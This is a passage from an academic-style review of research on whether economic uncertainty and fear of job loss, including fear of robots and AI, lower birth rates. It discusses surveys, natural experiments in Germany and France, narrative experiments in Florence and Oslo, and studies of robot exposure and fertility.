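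The evidence is stronger for the direction of the result than for its size. Higher uncertainty was still associated with fewer births when Gozgor and colleagues controlled for economic growth, unemployment, armed conflict and many other factors one at a time, although controlling for life expectancy made the association substantially smaller. In their sample of richer countries, rises in the index tended to come before rises in unemployment, so some of the fall in births may reflect job losses that had begun by the time couples were deciding whether to have a child. Analysts use the word "uncertainty" about elections, trade disputes and wars as well as jobs, so it is impossible to tell from the index which of these put people off having children.

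Studies do not always find a link between uncertainty and births. Gozgor and colleagues cite research that found none in Eastern Europe and Russia, where the collapse of communism had made the labour market more uncertain. They also cite a study by Chabé-Ferret and Gobbi, which found a link in the first half of the twentieth century that disappeared after the Second World War.

### Plans, and how sure people are of them

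With surveys, researchers can compare individuals within a country. Fahlén and Oláh, in *Economic uncertainty and first-birth intentions in Europe*, used survey answers from ten countries in 2004 and 2011, before and after the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. Fewer people planned to have a first child soon where the economy as a whole was less certain, and the link was stronger for men. A man's own position in the job market mattered in every type of welfare state they examined, while a woman's mattered only when she was young, and mainly in formerly communist countries and those that leave most care to families.

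Above the age of 30, unemployed women in some countries seemed to see motherhood as an attractive alternative to looking for work, again as the opportunity-cost argument predicts. Perceived income security also mattered less at older ages, as one would expect if older couples have more to lose by waiting. But Fahlén and Oláh surveyed different people in the two years and measured plans, so their results cannot show whether anyone had fewer children.

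Testa and Basten used a 2011 Eurobarometer survey that asked people in the 27 countries then in the European Union how many children they intended to have and how certain they were of having them. Childless people who thought their household's finances had got worse planned as many children as others did, but were less certain of having them. Among people with one child, their own view of the household finances made no difference, but they were less certain in countries where more people were pessimistic.

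The survey question behind this result was about how things had changed over the previous five years. People who said their household was worse off were therefore reporting a loss, or at least a perceived one, rather than a forecast, although the result is sometimes read as showing the effect of a gloomy outlook. Pessimists may also remember the past as worse than it was. Testa and Basten show that plans can look stable while people become less sure of them, but they leave open whether expected losses have the same effect.

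Badolato and colleagues analysed interviews with 41,492 American women aged 15 to 44, conducted between 2002 and 2019. The share who were unsure whether they wanted children stayed about the same, but young and childless women who intended to have children became less certain that they would. At some points, up to half of all women who intended to have children had doubts. Up to a quarter of the childless women who intended to have a child said it would not bother them if they never did. Surveys that only count intended children would not measure these doubts or how much women would mind not having children.

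Berrington and colleagues studied expected loss more directly, using survey answers about the future. Among 2,130 childless people aged 18 to 44 in the United Kingdom, surveyed between autumn 2022 and early 2023, those who expected to be financially worse off in three years were less likely to intend ever to have a child. The difference remained after allowing for household income and whether the person was working, so greater pessimism among poorer people does not fully explain it.

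By contrast, people who were more concerned about rising prices or unemployment in the national economy were no less likely to want children, once Berrington and colleagues controlled for other factors. This may be because inflation had just passed 10%, so nearly everyone was worried and there was little variation to measure. A simpler explanation is that people plan families around their own prospects, and don't judge those prospects by the state of the economy. If so, an alarming headline about AI and jobs should affect family plans only among readers who think it applies to them.

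Pessimism about money could still be a sign of something else. People who felt they were doing worse than their parents had at the same age were also less likely to want children, and some of them may simply be unhappy with their lives. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and childless people were more likely to take part, although Berrington and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this. Planning a child could also make people more pessimistic about money, since someone who intends to have a baby next year has good reason to expect less money in three years' time. The true effect of pessimism would then be larger than the measured one.

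### A benefit reform in Germany

A better design uses an event that makes some people more worried without first making them poorer. In the early 2000s the German government announced a reform, known as Hartz IV, that would replace an earnings-related benefit for the long-term unemployed with a flat-rate, means-tested one. Employed people kept their wages, but many would now lose more income if they lost their jobs, so their expected loss rose even if the probability of losing the job did not.

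Hofmann and Hohmeyer (2013), in *Perceived Economic Uncertainty and Fertility*, used the announcement to estimate the effect of strong economic concerns on a woman's chance of becoming pregnant in the following year. Their sample of 4,548 came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same households every year and asks how concerned people are about their economic situation.

They used instrumental variables, a method that isolates the part of people's worry that the announcement caused. Suppose the news raises the share of women with strong concerns from 20% to 30%, and the share who become pregnant the next year falls from 10% to 9.5%. In every 100 women, the 10 additional worried women account for 0.5 fewer pregnancies, so strong worry lowers a woman's chance of pregnancy by 0.5/10, or 5 percentage points. Women who were always anxious or never wanted children do not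 affect the result because they are in both the before and after figures.

Clark and Lepinteur estimate that strong concerns reduced pregnancies among women aged 26 to 44 who lived with a male partner by 25% to 50% of the average rate. The effect on the whole population would be smaller, because only some women become strongly worried. If an announcement made one woman in ten strongly worried and halved her chance of pregnancy, total pregnancies would fall by 5%.

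The method works only if the announcement affected pregnancies solely through worry. German unemployment was also rising in those years, and a weak job market could have reduced births by itself. The differences between groups make it less likely that the job market explains the whole decline. In their 2012 version of the study, Hofmann and Hohmeyer found that the couples most likely to be affected by the reform responded most. Women who did not work full-time had fewer pregnancies, as did couples who already had children. Childless couples, younger women and women in full-time jobs did not respond, although a general slump should have worried them too.

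When Hofmann and Hohmeyer estimated both partners' concerns together, they found that the woman's worries reduced fertility and the man's did not. The effect came mainly from middle-income couples in which the man was the main earner. Fahlén and Oláh found instead that men's circumstances matter more, but the two findings may be compatible. A woman who depends on her partner's wage may be the one who worries most about him losing it, in which case his job would affect fertility through her worries.

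Of the research on births in this section, Hofmann and Hohmeyer's German study comes nearest to meeting the three conditions for evidence that expected loss changes decisions. They measured a belief, used a shift in it that came from news, and observed pregnancies instead of plans. But they didn't study fear of technology. The reform was a definite law with a known date, whereas a worker who fears AI doesn't know whether or when it will take her job.

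### A layoff tax in France

Clark and Lepinteur looked for a similar natural experiment in which jobs themselves were at risk. France's Delalande tax, meant to protect older workers, charged private firms that laid them off. In January 1999 the government raised the tax for larger firms, generally those with 50 or more employees, but not for smaller ones. Laying off workers over 50 became more expensive for the larger firms, which gave them a reason to lay off younger staff instead and made the jobs of their workers under 50 less secure.

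The study followed 1,040 married or cohabiting workers under 50 with permanent private-sector jobs from 1995 to 2001. Clark and Lepinteur used the difference-in-differences method, comparing changes over time in large firms with changes in small ones. After the government announced the tax rise in 1998, satisfaction with job security fell in large firms by about a sixth of a standard deviation relative to small ones. The yearly chance of having a new child fell by 4 percentage points, which is more than half the average of about 7%.

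Everyone in the sample was still employed, so the drop does not come from people who had lost their jobs. France also introduced a 35-hour week at about the same time, and that law treated firms with fewer than 20 workers differently. When Clark and Lepinteur left those firms out, the effect was somewhat smaller but remained. They found no similar drop in large firms in Italy, Spain or Denmark, which makes a Europe-wide trend unlikely. The result was nearly the same when they used public employees as the comparison group.

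The fear was well founded, however, because layoffs of younger workers in large firms also rose. A worker who kept their job might still have seen colleagues leave, lost overtime, or had a partner who was laid off from another large firm. The French study therefore separates the effect of fear from that of a person's own job loss, but not from the effects of all these other losses.

The size of the effect is also a problem. Clark and Lepinteur report that the effect on births disappears once they hold perceived job security constant, and conclude that insecurity explains all of it. But if a fall in perceived security of a sixth of a standard deviation cuts the chance of a birth by 4 points, a fall of one standard deviation should cut it by 24 points, far more than the average chance of 7%. Perhaps a few workers became very frightened and the rest hardly changed, or the satisfaction question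 is a poor measure of fear. Chance could also have inflated the estimate, because the sample contains only about 320 births.

As in Germany, the effect appeared among people who were already parents. It was also concentrated among workers with higher wages and more education. Clark and Lepinteur conclude that job insecurity makes families smaller without making people less likely to become parents. Their data stop in 2001, though, so some parents may only have delayed having another child until after that.

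### Conceptions before recessions

If fear alone can reduce births, births might start to fall before a recession does much damage. Buckles and colleagues tested this with records of 109 million US births. They used the month of birth and the length of the pregnancy to work out when each child was conceived, then compared conceptions in each quarter with those in the same quarter a year earlier.

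Growth in conceptions began to fall several quarters before the recessions that started in 1990, 2001 and 2007. By the middle of 2007, conceptions were already below the previous year's level. Stock markets reached record highs that autumn, and many chief executives were still optimistic in December, when the recession began. Unemployment did not rise much until late 2008. There were over 100,000 fewer conceptions in the first three quarters of 2008 than in the same quarters of 2006.

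The data come from live births, so a rise in abortions or miscarriages could have produced the same pattern, but Buckles and colleagues found little sign of either. Births fell by nearly 70,000 between 2007 and 2008, while abortions rose by about 3,000, and first-trimester fetal deaths in New York State outside New York City did not rise noticeably before the recession.

They also asked whether conceptions help to predict economic growth, with the equation

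GDPₜ = αGDPₜ₋₁ + β₁Cₜ₋₁ + β₂Cₜ₋₂ + … + βₖCₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

GDPₜ is growth in national output in quarter t, Cₜ₋₁ is growth in conceptions one quarter earlier, and eₜ is what the equation leaves unexplained. If all the β terms are zero, past conceptions add nothing to a forecast based on past output. Economists call checking this a test of Granger causality, although it tests prediction and does not establish causation.

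In the basic test, conceptions had no significant predictive power over the whole period. They did when Buckles and colleagues used only the first four quarters of each recession, but that meant estimating at least six coefficients from twelve observations. A version that allowed rises and falls in conceptions to have different effects gave stronger results, including for the whole period. The graphs are more persuasive than these tests, since conceptions fell before all three recessions and never fell sharply at other times, although three recessions are very few. The pattern was absent between 1968 and 1988, when the records were also poorer. In the version published in 2021, Buckles and colleagues also report the pattern within individual US states and in many European countries.

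The early decline shows that couples responded before mass unemployment, but not that they were responding to fear, because nobody asked them. House prices were already falling in 2007, so many homeowners had lost wealth, and some workers may have lost overtime or bonuses that unemployment figures do not record. House prices cannot explain the earlier cases, since they did not fall before the 2001 recession and did not predict the one in 1990.

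Another difficulty is that conceptions also began to fall slightly before consumer confidence did. If couples stopped trying for a baby because they expected hard times, a monthly survey about jobs and income should have picked up that expectation by then. Perhaps people of childbearing age noticed trouble earlier than the average respondent, for example because young workers found it harder to get hired or promoted. If so, they were reacting partly to what had already happened to them or their friends. Buckles and colleagues say only that whatever caused the recessions also affected fertility, and did so before it affected much of the economy.

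Their results undermine a common reason for dismissing the role of expectations. Gary Becker argued in 1960 that short-term swings in income should have little effect on births, because it takes about ten months on average to conceive and another nine to have the child. But couples can stop trying immediately, so a decision to stop shows up in the data much sooner than a decision to start again. Most earlier studies missed the early fall in conceptions because they used yearly figures, which hide it, or compared births with unemployment, which rises late.

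### Births after the economy recovers

If couples only postpone births during a recession, births should later rise above their normal level to make up the shortfall. Suppose a town normally has 100 births a year, and the number drops to 95 in each of two recession years. If it then returns to 100, the town still has ten fewer children than it would have had without the recession. Making up the difference would take two years with 105 births, or a longer period slightly above 100.

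The share of postponed births that couples later have varies. After the 2001 recession, growth in US conceptions recovered along with the economy. After the recessions of 1990 and 2007, conceptions kept falling even as output grew again, which Buckles and colleagues call a "baby-less recovery". They cite Currie and Schwandt (2014), who followed groups of women by birth year and found that unemployment can have lasting effects on fertility, even for women who are young at the time. Some couples who wait can no longer conceive, as in Sommer's model. Others may separate or get used to a smaller family.

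The decline in fertility since the Great Recession has lasted much longer than the downturn. In England and Wales, the total fertility rate fell from 1.94 in 2012 to 1.44 in 2023, although employment had recovered and grown by 2019. The US rate also kept falling while unemployment came down. If births simply followed the economy, they should have risen in those years.

Comolli's explanation is that people still felt uncertain after unemployment had returned to its earlier level. This may be right, because wages in the United Kingdom stagnated for a decade and many of the new jobs had unpredictable hours, so the unemployment rate made young people's prospects look better than they were. A broad measure of economic uncertainty examined by Buckles and colleagues also stays fairly high as recessions end. But anyone can use hidden fear to explain a fall in births in good times, so the explanation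 is worth little unless surveys show that fear rose or stayed high among the people who had fewer children.

Over the same period, teenage conception rates in the United Kingdom halved, and more American women began using long-acting contraceptives around the time of the Great Recession. The shift in priorities away from parenthood that Kearney and Levine found would also explain why births kept falling after employment recovered.

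The German and French results do not fit this longer decline well. In both countries, fear reduced births among couples who already had children, but neither study found a clear effect on people without any. The recent fall in Northern Europe and the English-speaking countries comes largely from fewer first births, and in the United Kingdom mostly among people under 30. Fear of losing a job or its benefits may affect young childless people in ways that neither study was large enough to detect. They may also be put off by a broader belief about the future their child would live in, which a question about their own job security would not measure.

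## Experiments on imagined futures and plans for children

Norway's total fertility rate fell from 1.98 in 2009 to 1.53 in 2019, although the Great Recession barely affected the country and its economy grew throughout those years. Births also fell in Southern Europe, where far more people had lost work. Vignoli, Guetto and colleagues suggest in *A reflection on economic uncertainty and fertility in Europe* that people deciding about children act on shared stories about the future as well as on their own circumstances.

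The idea that imagined futures influence decisions about having children is adapted from the sociologist Jens Beckert, who wrote about investors in *Imagined Futures* (2016). Investors in a new kind of product can't calculate the likely return because nobody knows the odds. Beckert argued that they invest anyway because they can imagine the product succeeding. A couple considering having a child can't calculate how the next twenty years will go either, so they have to rely partly on imagination.

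A narrative of the future is a socially shared story about what will happen, which people may act on regardless of their own situation. It differs from a probability estimate because it includes causes and a course of action. An accountant might think she has a 20% chance of losing her job to software, believe that accountants who retrain early will be fine, and delay having a child until she has retrained. A colleague who also puts the risk at 20% might conclude that careers have become unreliable, decide that it is better to build her life around a family, and have a child sooner. Friedman, Hechter and Kanazawa proposed this second response in 1994, arguing that having a child makes an uncertain life more predictable.

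General pessimism is a tendency to expect things to go badly in any part of life, whereas a narrative has specific content that people can pass on. Even a cheerful person in a secure job can pick up a narrative from a newspaper or a parent. Vignoli and colleagues suggest that Southern European parents who had permanent jobs teach their children that a temporary contract is no basis for a family. In Britain, where young people have long started out in insecure jobs, the same contract may seem normal. This would explain why British fertility held up for decades despite the insecurity, but such explanations are easy to construct once the birth rate is known.

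Some evidence links stories to actual births. Vignoli and colleagues cite La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), who found that births fell in parts of Brazil after the arrival of Globo, a television channel whose soap operas showed small families. But the programmes portrayed a way of life and contained no predictions about jobs. Researchers can test a story about future work by giving it to some people and not to others.

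### The Florence and Oslo experiments

Vignoli, Minello and colleagues (2022), in *Narratives of the Future Affect Fertility*, ran such an experiment at the universities of Florence and Oslo between June 2019 and February 2020. In Florence they tested both partners in 400 couples in which the woman was aged 20 to 40. Survey agencies recruited the couples without mentioning families or the economy, and made sure the sample included enough people with permanent jobs, temporary jobs and no job.

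A computer assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first read a mock newspaper article predicting that over the next three years unemployment would rise and insecure contracts would spread, especially among the young. The second read that permanent contracts and full-time jobs would become more common and work would be easier to find. The third read nothing. The researchers told the first two groups to imagine themselves in the future they had read about. They then asked everyone to answer the question "Do you intend to have a child in the next three years" on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 10 (definitely yes).

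| Average intention (0–10) | Florence | Oslo |
|---|---|---|
| Negative article | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| No article | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Positive article | 6.9 | 5.2 |

After adjusting for income, employment, age and other characteristics, Vignoli and colleagues estimate that the negative article lowered intentions in Florence by 0.75 points and the positive one raised them by 1.9. They write that the negative effect in Italy was not statistically significant, but their own results give a p-value of 0.025 for the whole sample, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect was clear among women (−1.2) but too small to distinguish from zero among men (−0.4). Women in neither city responded to bad news by planning a child sooner, contrary to what Friedman and colleagues' theory would suggest.

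The positive article had more effect in Italy, where youth unemployment had reached 43% in 2014, and the negative article had more effect in prosperous Norway. Vignoli and colleagues found a similar pattern among individuals. The positive article had its largest effect on people in insecure work, especially those on temporary contracts, while the negative article had a clear effect only on people with permanent jobs. They conclude that stories about a future unlike the reader's present have the most influence. Even without reading an article, Italians may have expected a bad job market, in which case the negative article added little to what they expected.

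The comparison between countries is less certain than this suggests. The effect of the positive article differed between Florence and Oslo (1.9 and 0.7) by more than chance would easily explain, but the difference for the negative article (−0.75 and −1.3) could well be chance, judging from the reported p-values. Italy and Norway also differ in childcare, parental leave and many other ways besides their job markets.

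*The Impact of Narratives of the Future on Fertility Intentions in Norway*, by Lappegård, Kristensen and colleagues, reanalyses the Oslo experiment using the average of the two partners' answers. Partners had answered at the same time in separate rooms, so neither could see what the other wrote. Among 382 couples who lived together, the negative article lowered intentions by 1.2 points and the positive one raised them by 1.0, with no difference between men and women. Because the data are largely the same, this is not an independent replication.

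The second analysis gives little support to the idea that stories affect people most when their own situation differs from the one in the story. Lappegård and colleagues found that the articles had similar effects on couples with high and low incomes. Employment made a difference only where the woman worked and the man did not, and just ten such couples had read the negative article. The employment categories may have hidden a real difference, since they combined temporary and permanent workers, and two thirds of the people counted as not employed were students, who are not necessarily in a bad position.

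In separate analyses, only the negative article had a statistically significant effect on childless couples, and only the positive one did on parents. In the German and French studies of pregnancies and births, by contrast, insecurity mainly affected people who already had children. The Oslo subgroups are small, but the result leaves open the possibility that bad news about work discourages people from becoming parents at all.

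### Job security compared with other concerns

Ramos, Kreyenfeld and colleagues (2025) compared fear of job loss with the prospect of caring for an elderly parent in *Future Caregiving Responsibilities, Employment Uncertainties, and Expected Childbearing Behavior*. In 2022, 1,750 people in a nationally representative German survey each read five short descriptions of a fictional couple, Tom and Lena. In every description, the couple had stable full-time jobs and agreed that they might have children. The descriptions randomly varied who feared losing their job (Tom, Lena, both or neither) and how much care Lena's mother would need. Respondents rated, from 0 to 10, how likely the couple was to have a child within three years.

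When both partners feared losing their jobs, the rating dropped by 1.9 points. It fell further when only Tom was worried than when only Lena was. When Lena would soon have to look after her mother alone, the rating dropped by 2.8 points, from 5.8 to 3.0. This larger drop doesn't show that care matters more than work in general, because Lena was certain to become a carer, while the job losses were only possible. Respondents may also have assumed that a sick grandmother could not help with the baby.

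Tom and Lena are still employed, so the experiment separates the fear of losing a job from actually losing one. But respondents were predicting what another couple would do, and more than 60% of the ratings came from people over 50, so the answers are better evidence of when Germans think it is sensible to have a child than of anyone's own plans. Ramos and colleagues found similar answers across social classes, and whether or not respondents feared for their own jobs, as one would expect if the whole country shared a story about needing secure work before having a child. However, only about 28 respondents had major worries about their own jobs, which is too few to show whether such people answer differently.

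In *Beyond Usual Suspects*, Kurowska, Matysiak and Grabowska (2025) asked 1,337 Poles aged 20 to 35, who had one child or none, about their own plans. In the survey, held in November 2024, each person saw four possible futures and rated, again from 0 to 10, whether they would decide to have a child in each. The futures varied in six features: the chance of finding a stable, well-paid job, the chance of buying a home, childcare, men's share of housework and childcare, the pace of climate change, and access to legal abortion when a fetus has an incurable defect. Each feature was either the same as now or better. Because the features vary independently, this design, called a factorial survey, lets researchers estimate the effect of each one separately.

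Job security and housing ranked fairly high in all four groups that Kurowska and colleagues studied. Job security came first among mothers and fathers. Among childless women, abortion access had the largest effect, followed by job security. Poland's constitutional court had ruled in 2020 that fetal defects were no longer legal grounds for abortion, so these women would have to continue a pregnancy even if the fetus had a defect. Childless men were the least responsive group, and housing and childcare affected them most. Slower climate change had little or no effect in any group.

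Individual respondents gave fairly similar answers to all four futures. The standard deviation within a person's answers was 1.0 to 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 to 2.9 between people in the same group. Most of the variation therefore came from how much people wanted a child in the first place, rather than from the conditions the researchers described.

The ranking also depends on how large an improvement each respondent imagined, since "much better" job prospects and a "significantly" slower pace of climate change can't be measured in the same unit. Kurowska and colleagues offered only improvements, so their results don't show how people would respond if job prospects got worse. One can't simply reverse the Polish estimates, because good and bad news had effects of very different sizes in Florence.

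### What the answers measure

In Florence and Oslo, participants answered as if the article's prediction had come true, whether or not they believed it. The researchers checked whether readers saw the negative article as negative, and most did, but this does not show that they found it convincing. A real news story usually changes how likely people think a future is, without making them certain of it.

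This makes a large difference to the likely effect. Suppose people already see a 20% chance of the bad job market in the article, and their intention is an average over the futures they consider possible. If a news story raised that chance to 30%, the Florence estimate implies that their intention would fall by about 0.1 points instead of 0.75. The effect might also fade, which the study couldn't detect because participants answered right after reading and nobody asked them again a month later. But people hear stories about AI and jobs repeatedly, which could have a stronger effect than a single article.

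Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone asked about having a child right after reading a gloomy article about jobs can easily see the connection, and may give a lower number because it seems the sensible answer.

*Economic resources and parity among US women* (Behrman, Marshall and Percheski, 2026) reports a choice experiment designed to avoid this problem. In this kind of survey, people choose between hypothetical options whose features vary at random. In 2023, 1,794 American women aged 18 to 35 each chose between five pairs of imaginary family situations. The number of children was only one of several features, so the study's purpose was hard to guess. If money limits family size, women should have favoured larger families more when the family had plenty left after paying its bills than when it struggled to pay them, but Behrman and colleagues found no evidence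 of this.

This casts doubt on the claim that economic conditions determine how many children people want, but it doesn't directly contradict the Florence results. Behrman and colleagues varied a family's present finances rather than its prospects, and asked about the number of children rather than about having one within three years. A woman may want two children whatever her income and still wait for a secure job before having the first. A study of American lottery winners by Bulman, Goodman and Isen (2022), which Behrman and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. Winning didn't change how many children people aged 25 to 44 went on to have, but it led them to have children slightly sooner.

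The main argument for these experiments is that random assignment separates people's beliefs from their circumstances, which surveys comparing pessimists with optimists cannot fully do. In Florence, the people who read the bad news were on average similar to those who read nothing, and none of them lost income between reading the article and answering the question. *Flexible Working Arrangements and Fertility Intentions*, a report on an experiment in Singapore, adds that observational data are particularly poor at showing how people would respond to conditions that do not yet exist.

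That is a good reason to believe the articles caused the difference in answers. The Florence and Oslo experiments clearly meet the second of the three conditions for evidence that expected job loss changes decisions, because incomes had not changed. They meet the first only partly, because participants imagined a future and may not have come to expect it. They don't meet the third, because nobody recorded whether the couples had children.

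### From plans to births

People often do not have children when they plan to. Vignoli and colleagues report that 62% of Italians who definitely intended to have a child within three years had one in that time. In Norway, 57% of those who intended to have one within four years did so. The two figures cover different periods and degrees of certainty about the plan, so they do not show that Italians are more likely to carry out their plans. Brzozowska and Beaujouan (2020), in *Assessing Short-Term Fertility Intentions and Their Realisation*, warn that the main European survey of such plans did not ask a key question consistently in Austria, France, Italy and Poland.

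Stated intentions are still among the best available predictors of births. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The organisers scored predictions from 0 to 1, where 1 meant identifying everyone who had a child and nobody else. A simple model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64. The best model, which could also use the rest of the survey, scored 0.76, but most entries did worse than the simple model.

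Even the best survey model missed a third of the people who had a child. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because chance partly determines whether a couple conceives in a given month, whether a pregnancy lasts and whether contraception fails. Sivak and colleagues simulated these chance events and estimated that a model that predicted everything else perfectly would score between 0.86 and 0.94. The gap between the best model's score and that range reflects imperfect data and methods, or other kinds of chance.

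A change in intentions should therefore produce a smaller change in births. Suppose a story leads 10 couples in every 100 to drop their plan to have a child within three years. If 60% of couples with a plan have a child in that time, and 10% of couples without one do, the story prevents 5 births rather than 10. This estimate assumes that the 10 couples behave like couples who never had a plan. If the story's effect wears off after a week, they may go ahead as before, in which case it prevents no births.

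The experiments also can't show whether people would postpone having a child or give up on having one, because the questions in Florence, Oslo and Germany covered only the next three years and the Polish question gave no date.

### Stories about automation

None of these experiments used a scenario about automation or AI. The articles in Florence and Oslo described contracts and unemployment without attributing either to machines, and Tom and Lena's fears had no stated cause. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, did give randomly chosen Americans and Germans information about automation, but studied its effect on worries about work.

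The experiments support the prediction that if people became convinced secure jobs would soon be scarce, many would say they were less likely to have a child soon, whether they thought the cause was AI or something else. If Vignoli and colleagues are right that stories matter most when they differ from a person's present situation, AI forecasts should have the largest effect on people like the accountant, who has a permanent job and has never lost one. This prediction is more doubtful, since Lappegård and colleagues found little evidence of such a pattern in Oslo.

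It is harder to predict how people would respond to the content of stories about AI. The mock articles described the next three years, and a reader could assume that a bad job market would recover, as it does after a recession. Someone who thinks AI will permanently reduce the need for human work has less reason to postpone having children until conditions improve. Forecasts about AI also often combine job losses with great wealth, whereas each article contained only good news or only bad news. The articles also did not cover the fear of the husband in the Reddit post, which was about his child's prospects rather than his own.

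A direct test would randomly assign people to read an article predicting job losses from AI, an article predicting the same losses from a recession, or neither. The researchers would ask participants about their actual expectations and plans, without telling them to imagine anything, and then count births over several years. The study would have to be much larger than the Florence experiment, which had 800 participants in all. If 20% of people normally had a child within three years and an article reduced that to 19%, the researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

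## Robots, AI and births

Industrial robots have been taking over factory work for more than thirty years, so researchers can study how births changed in places where robots spread. The number of robots worldwide grew from about 0.6 million in 1993 to more than 4 million in 2023.

Exposure to a technology is how much employers use it, or could use it, in a person's region, industry or occupation. Being exposed is different from expecting to be replaced. A welder in a car plant with many robots may feel safe because the robots keep the plant competitive, while a clerk in a town with no robots may expect a computer to take her job. Exposure can also lower wages, improve jobs or change nothing, so fear of being replaced is only one possible reason if births fall in exposed places.

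### Estimating exposure from old jobs

The International Federation of Robotics counts robots by country and industry, but not by region. Researchers therefore estimate a region's exposure from the industries it had before robots became common. Costanzo uses the formula

Exposureᵣₜ = Σᵢ (Lᵢᵣ / Lᵣ) × (Rᵢₜ / Lᵢ)

Lᵢᵣ / Lᵣ is the share of region r's workers who were in industry i in 1995. Rᵢₜ / Lᵢ is the number of robots nationwide in that industry in year t, per thousand people who worked in it in 1995.

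Suppose a country has 50 robots per thousand workers in car making and 5 per thousand in food processing. A region with 20% of its workers in cars and 10% in food scores 10.5 (0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 5). A region with 2% in cars and 30% in food scores 2.5. This method doesn't require robot counts for each region, but it assumes that car plants in both regions automate at the same pace.

Economists call this a shift-share measure. They use old employment figures because robots may have changed where people work since then. Firms could still buy robots for reasons that also affect births (ageing countries automate more, for example), so researchers often use robot adoption in other countries as an instrument. Hofmann and Hohmeyer also used an instrument in their work on the German benefit reform. Robot adoption in French car plants reflects technical progress that also leads Austrian plants to automate,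 but it should not otherwise affect births in Austria.

### Marriage and births in the United States and China

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, applied this method to 741 local labour markets in the United States between 2005 and 2016. They found no effect on overall fertility. But where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, fertility was 12% lower among married women and 15% higher outside marriage. Divorces were 9% higher and cohabitation 10% higher. Marriages were 1% lower, but that difference could have been due to chance.

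Anelli and colleagues attribute these changes to the declining prospects of men. Robots hurt men's employment and earnings more than women's, and narrowed the income gap between them by 4.2%. In Gary Becker's theory, women then have less to gain financially from marrying. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued instead that men who lose good jobs become less attractive as husbands, regardless of what women earn. The data fit both explanations. Because men had already lost work and pay, the American results are weak evidence about the effects of fearing future job loss. Some couples may also have had the children they would have had anyway, but without marrying.

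Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2022), in *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?*, found that exposure to robots in China lowered wages and employment but reduced the number of children by only about 1%. Families borrowed more, which kept up their spending, and put more time and money into their children's education. Giuntella and colleagues found no effect on marriage, whereas *Crisis or New Norm?*, a conference paper based on 53,230 Chinese survey responses from 2006 to 2018, reports that people in provinces with more robots married later and less often, and planned fewer children. The two studies' findings on children are compatible.

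### Regions of Europe

A 2023 study by Anna Matysiak, a demographer at the University of Warsaw, and two co-authors found that robots reduced fertility in European regions that were industrial, had less educated workers or lagged in technology. Fertility rose in more prosperous regions with a highly skilled population (results summarised in Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026, *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*).

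Costanzo studied women's average age at first birth in 59 regions of seven European countries between 2000 and 2021. Overall, the study found no significant link between robots and this age. With other factors held constant, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with first births 0.04 years later.

Costanzo then compared regions by women's education. He classed a region as mid-skilled if the share of women whose highest qualification was at or just above upper secondary level exceeded that year's European average. He defined low-skilled and high-skilled regions similarly, and a region can belong to more than one group. The coefficient was +0.225 years for mid-skilled regions, −0.324 for low-skilled ones and −0.234 for high-skilled ones. He interprets these as first births nearly three months later in mid-skilled regions and three to four months earlier in the others.

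However, each coefficient measures how the effect of robots in one group of regions differs from the effect in the rest, not the total effect in that group. In regions that were not mid-skilled, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with first births 0.185 years earlier. Adding the mid-skilled coefficient of 0.225 gives a total of +0.04 years for mid-skilled regions, a delay of about two weeks. The totals for low-skilled and high-skilled regions are −0.28 and −0.18 years. Costanzo's data therefore show earlier births in some regions much more clearly than later births in mid-skilled ones, but fear of robots would explain only the later births.

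The differences between regions seem connected to robots. They remained when Costanzo left out the car industry, dropped each country in turn or compared years further apart. They also appeared later in countries where robots spread later. Total births stayed broadly stable, because changes at younger and older ages offset each other. In mid-skilled regions, births to women in their early twenties dipped slightly relative to other regions, and births to women around 31 rose by more.

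Costanzo's explanation is that robots took jobs from mid-skilled women and created jobs for others. Employment among women aged 25 to 34 did change in this way up to 2007, but the pattern weakened and in some cases reversed when he included later years. Job prospects may have changed the timing of births at first, but they are a doubtful explanation for the whole period covered by his birth data, which run to 2021.

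### Individual workers in Sweden

Regional averages can't show which people changed their behaviour. Matysiak and colleagues used Swedish population registers to link each person's births to the growth of robots in that person's own industry. They followed about three million women and a similar number of men between 1994 and 2017, at ages 18 to 45.

The results are hazard ratios, so a ratio of 0.96 for first births means that childless people were 4% less likely to have a child at any given time if robot adoption in their industry was one standard deviation higher. For people in work, the average ratio was 0.96 for men's first births and between 0.97 and 1.02 for all other births, so robots made little difference overall. There were larger differences by education and among people who had left work.

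| Group | First birth | Second birth | Third birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women in work** | | | |
| Up to upper secondary school | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Post-secondary, below a bachelor's degree | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| **Men in work** | | | |
| Up to upper secondary school | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Post-secondary, below a bachelor's degree | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
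| Bachelor's degree or higher | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| **Out of work, by industry of last job** | | | |
| Women | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Men | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Men with the least education were less likely to become fathers as robots spread in their industry, and men with degrees were more likely to. The pattern was less regular for women, since robots made almost no difference to those with the least education. Matysiak and colleagues got similar results when they used robot adoption in Finland as an instrument, but those estimates are much less precise.

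Comparing people in and out of work better separates the effect of fearing job loss from the effect of losing a job. Births hardly changed on average among people still in work, who could fear for their jobs but had not lost them. Births fell most among people who no longer had a job, although some of them had probably left for reasons unrelated to robots. This suggests that losing work affected births more than expecting to lose it.

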